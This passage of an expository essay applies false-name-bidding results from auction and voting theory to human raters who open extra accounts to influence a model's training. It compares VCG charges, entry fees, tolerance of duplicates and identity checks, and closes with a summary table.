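This weakness of VCG first became known in auctions. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two goods. One bidder values each good at 7 and both at 14, while a rival values the pair at 12 and either good alone at nothing. The first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If that bidder instead uses two identities, each bidding 7 for a different good, each identity wins its good and pays 5, for a total of 10.

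Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. They also show that VCG is false-name-proof if adding bidders raises the total surplus by less when more bidders are already present.

Supporters of the same change to a model usually do the opposite, because they reinforce each other. In the example above, if nobody wanted B, ten supporters of A could get a total reward of 5.25 after the penalty. Ten more would raise the total by 5.75, because the model would move further towards A for all 20 of them.

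Uncertainty about other participants can sometimes discourage such splitting. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies bidders who know only the distribution of other people's preferences, and finds that VCG's resistance to false names depends on that distribution. But in the example with two responses, as long as no probability reaches 0% or 100%, the charge of w²/400 doesn't depend on the other groups' reports, so splitting saves money whatever they report.

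### Entry fees

Charging a fee for each registration can remove the gain from extra accounts, but it also discourages smaller groups from registering at all. In the example, each registration adds 4 to the reward of the group of 40 after the training charge, so a fee of 4 removes the gain from the first registration as well as the second. The group would be no better off taking part than staying out, and any smaller group would be worse off. A group of ten, for instance, gains only 0.25 before the fee by registering honestly.

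Lesca, Todo and Yokoo describe the same conflict for auctions. An auction cannot be both efficient and false-name-proof if participation must also be worthwhile for everyone, so they consider settings where social norms or reputation make participation mandatory. A company could require its own departments to take part in training a shared model, but it cannot require this of the public, and people hired to label data expect to be paid for their work, not to pay for its effect on the model.

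Developers can pay raters for honesty instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older methods for getting honest judgments when nobody can check the answer directly, including payments for giving the same answer as someone else. Such payments don't discourage extra accounts, because a rater whose accounts receive the same item can give the same answer from each and collect every payment.

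### Tolerating some extra accounts

A developer may prefer to keep a responsive rule and accept that some raters have extra accounts. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) models each voter as drawing a random number of identities. The organiser can influence the distribution of that number, for instance with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The paper proposes a way to compare such distributions and a statistical test of whether an election probably had the right winner.

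For example, suppose each of 100 raters has a 5% chance of holding four accounts and otherwise holds one. If 60 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, A wins a majority of accounts more than 99.9% of the time. At 52 to 48, A wins nearly 80% of the time. The unanimity rule would reduce A's chance to 50% in both cases, so majority vote is far better here, even with the extra accounts.

This argument works only if supporters of A and B are equally likely to have extra accounts. That may be roughly true when people open them for pay, but not when a campaign opens them to help its preferred option win.

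### What each route gives up

The table compares these rules with the weighting rules covered earlier. A rule is responsive if its outcome closely follows what most raters want, and deterministic if it uses no randomness.

| Route | Extra accounts it makes unprofitable | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per comparison | Those that split a fixed amount of work | Equal voice, because busy raters count for more |
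| Minimum number of comparisons, then equal weight per comparison | Those that split a fixed amount of work | Equal voice and low-volume raters |
| Unanimous vote or coin flip | Any number | Responsiveness and determinism |
| Adopting a feature if anyone wants it, or only if everyone does | Any number, if preferences are separable | Responsiveness and neutrality |
| Fixed default on a scale | Any number, if preferences are single-peaked | Responsiveness and neutrality |
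| Wagman and Conitzer's individual rule | Any number paid for by one rater, if the cost is known | Determinism in close votes |
| Wagman and Conitzer's group rule | Any number paid for by a group, if the cost is known | Responsiveness and determinism |
| VCG charges | None reliably, though they stop a single registration from overstating its size | Free participation |
| VCG charges with a high enough entry fee | Additional registrations in the example above | Free participation and small groups |
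| One verified account per person, with equal weight | Those that the identity check catches | Participation without proof of identity |
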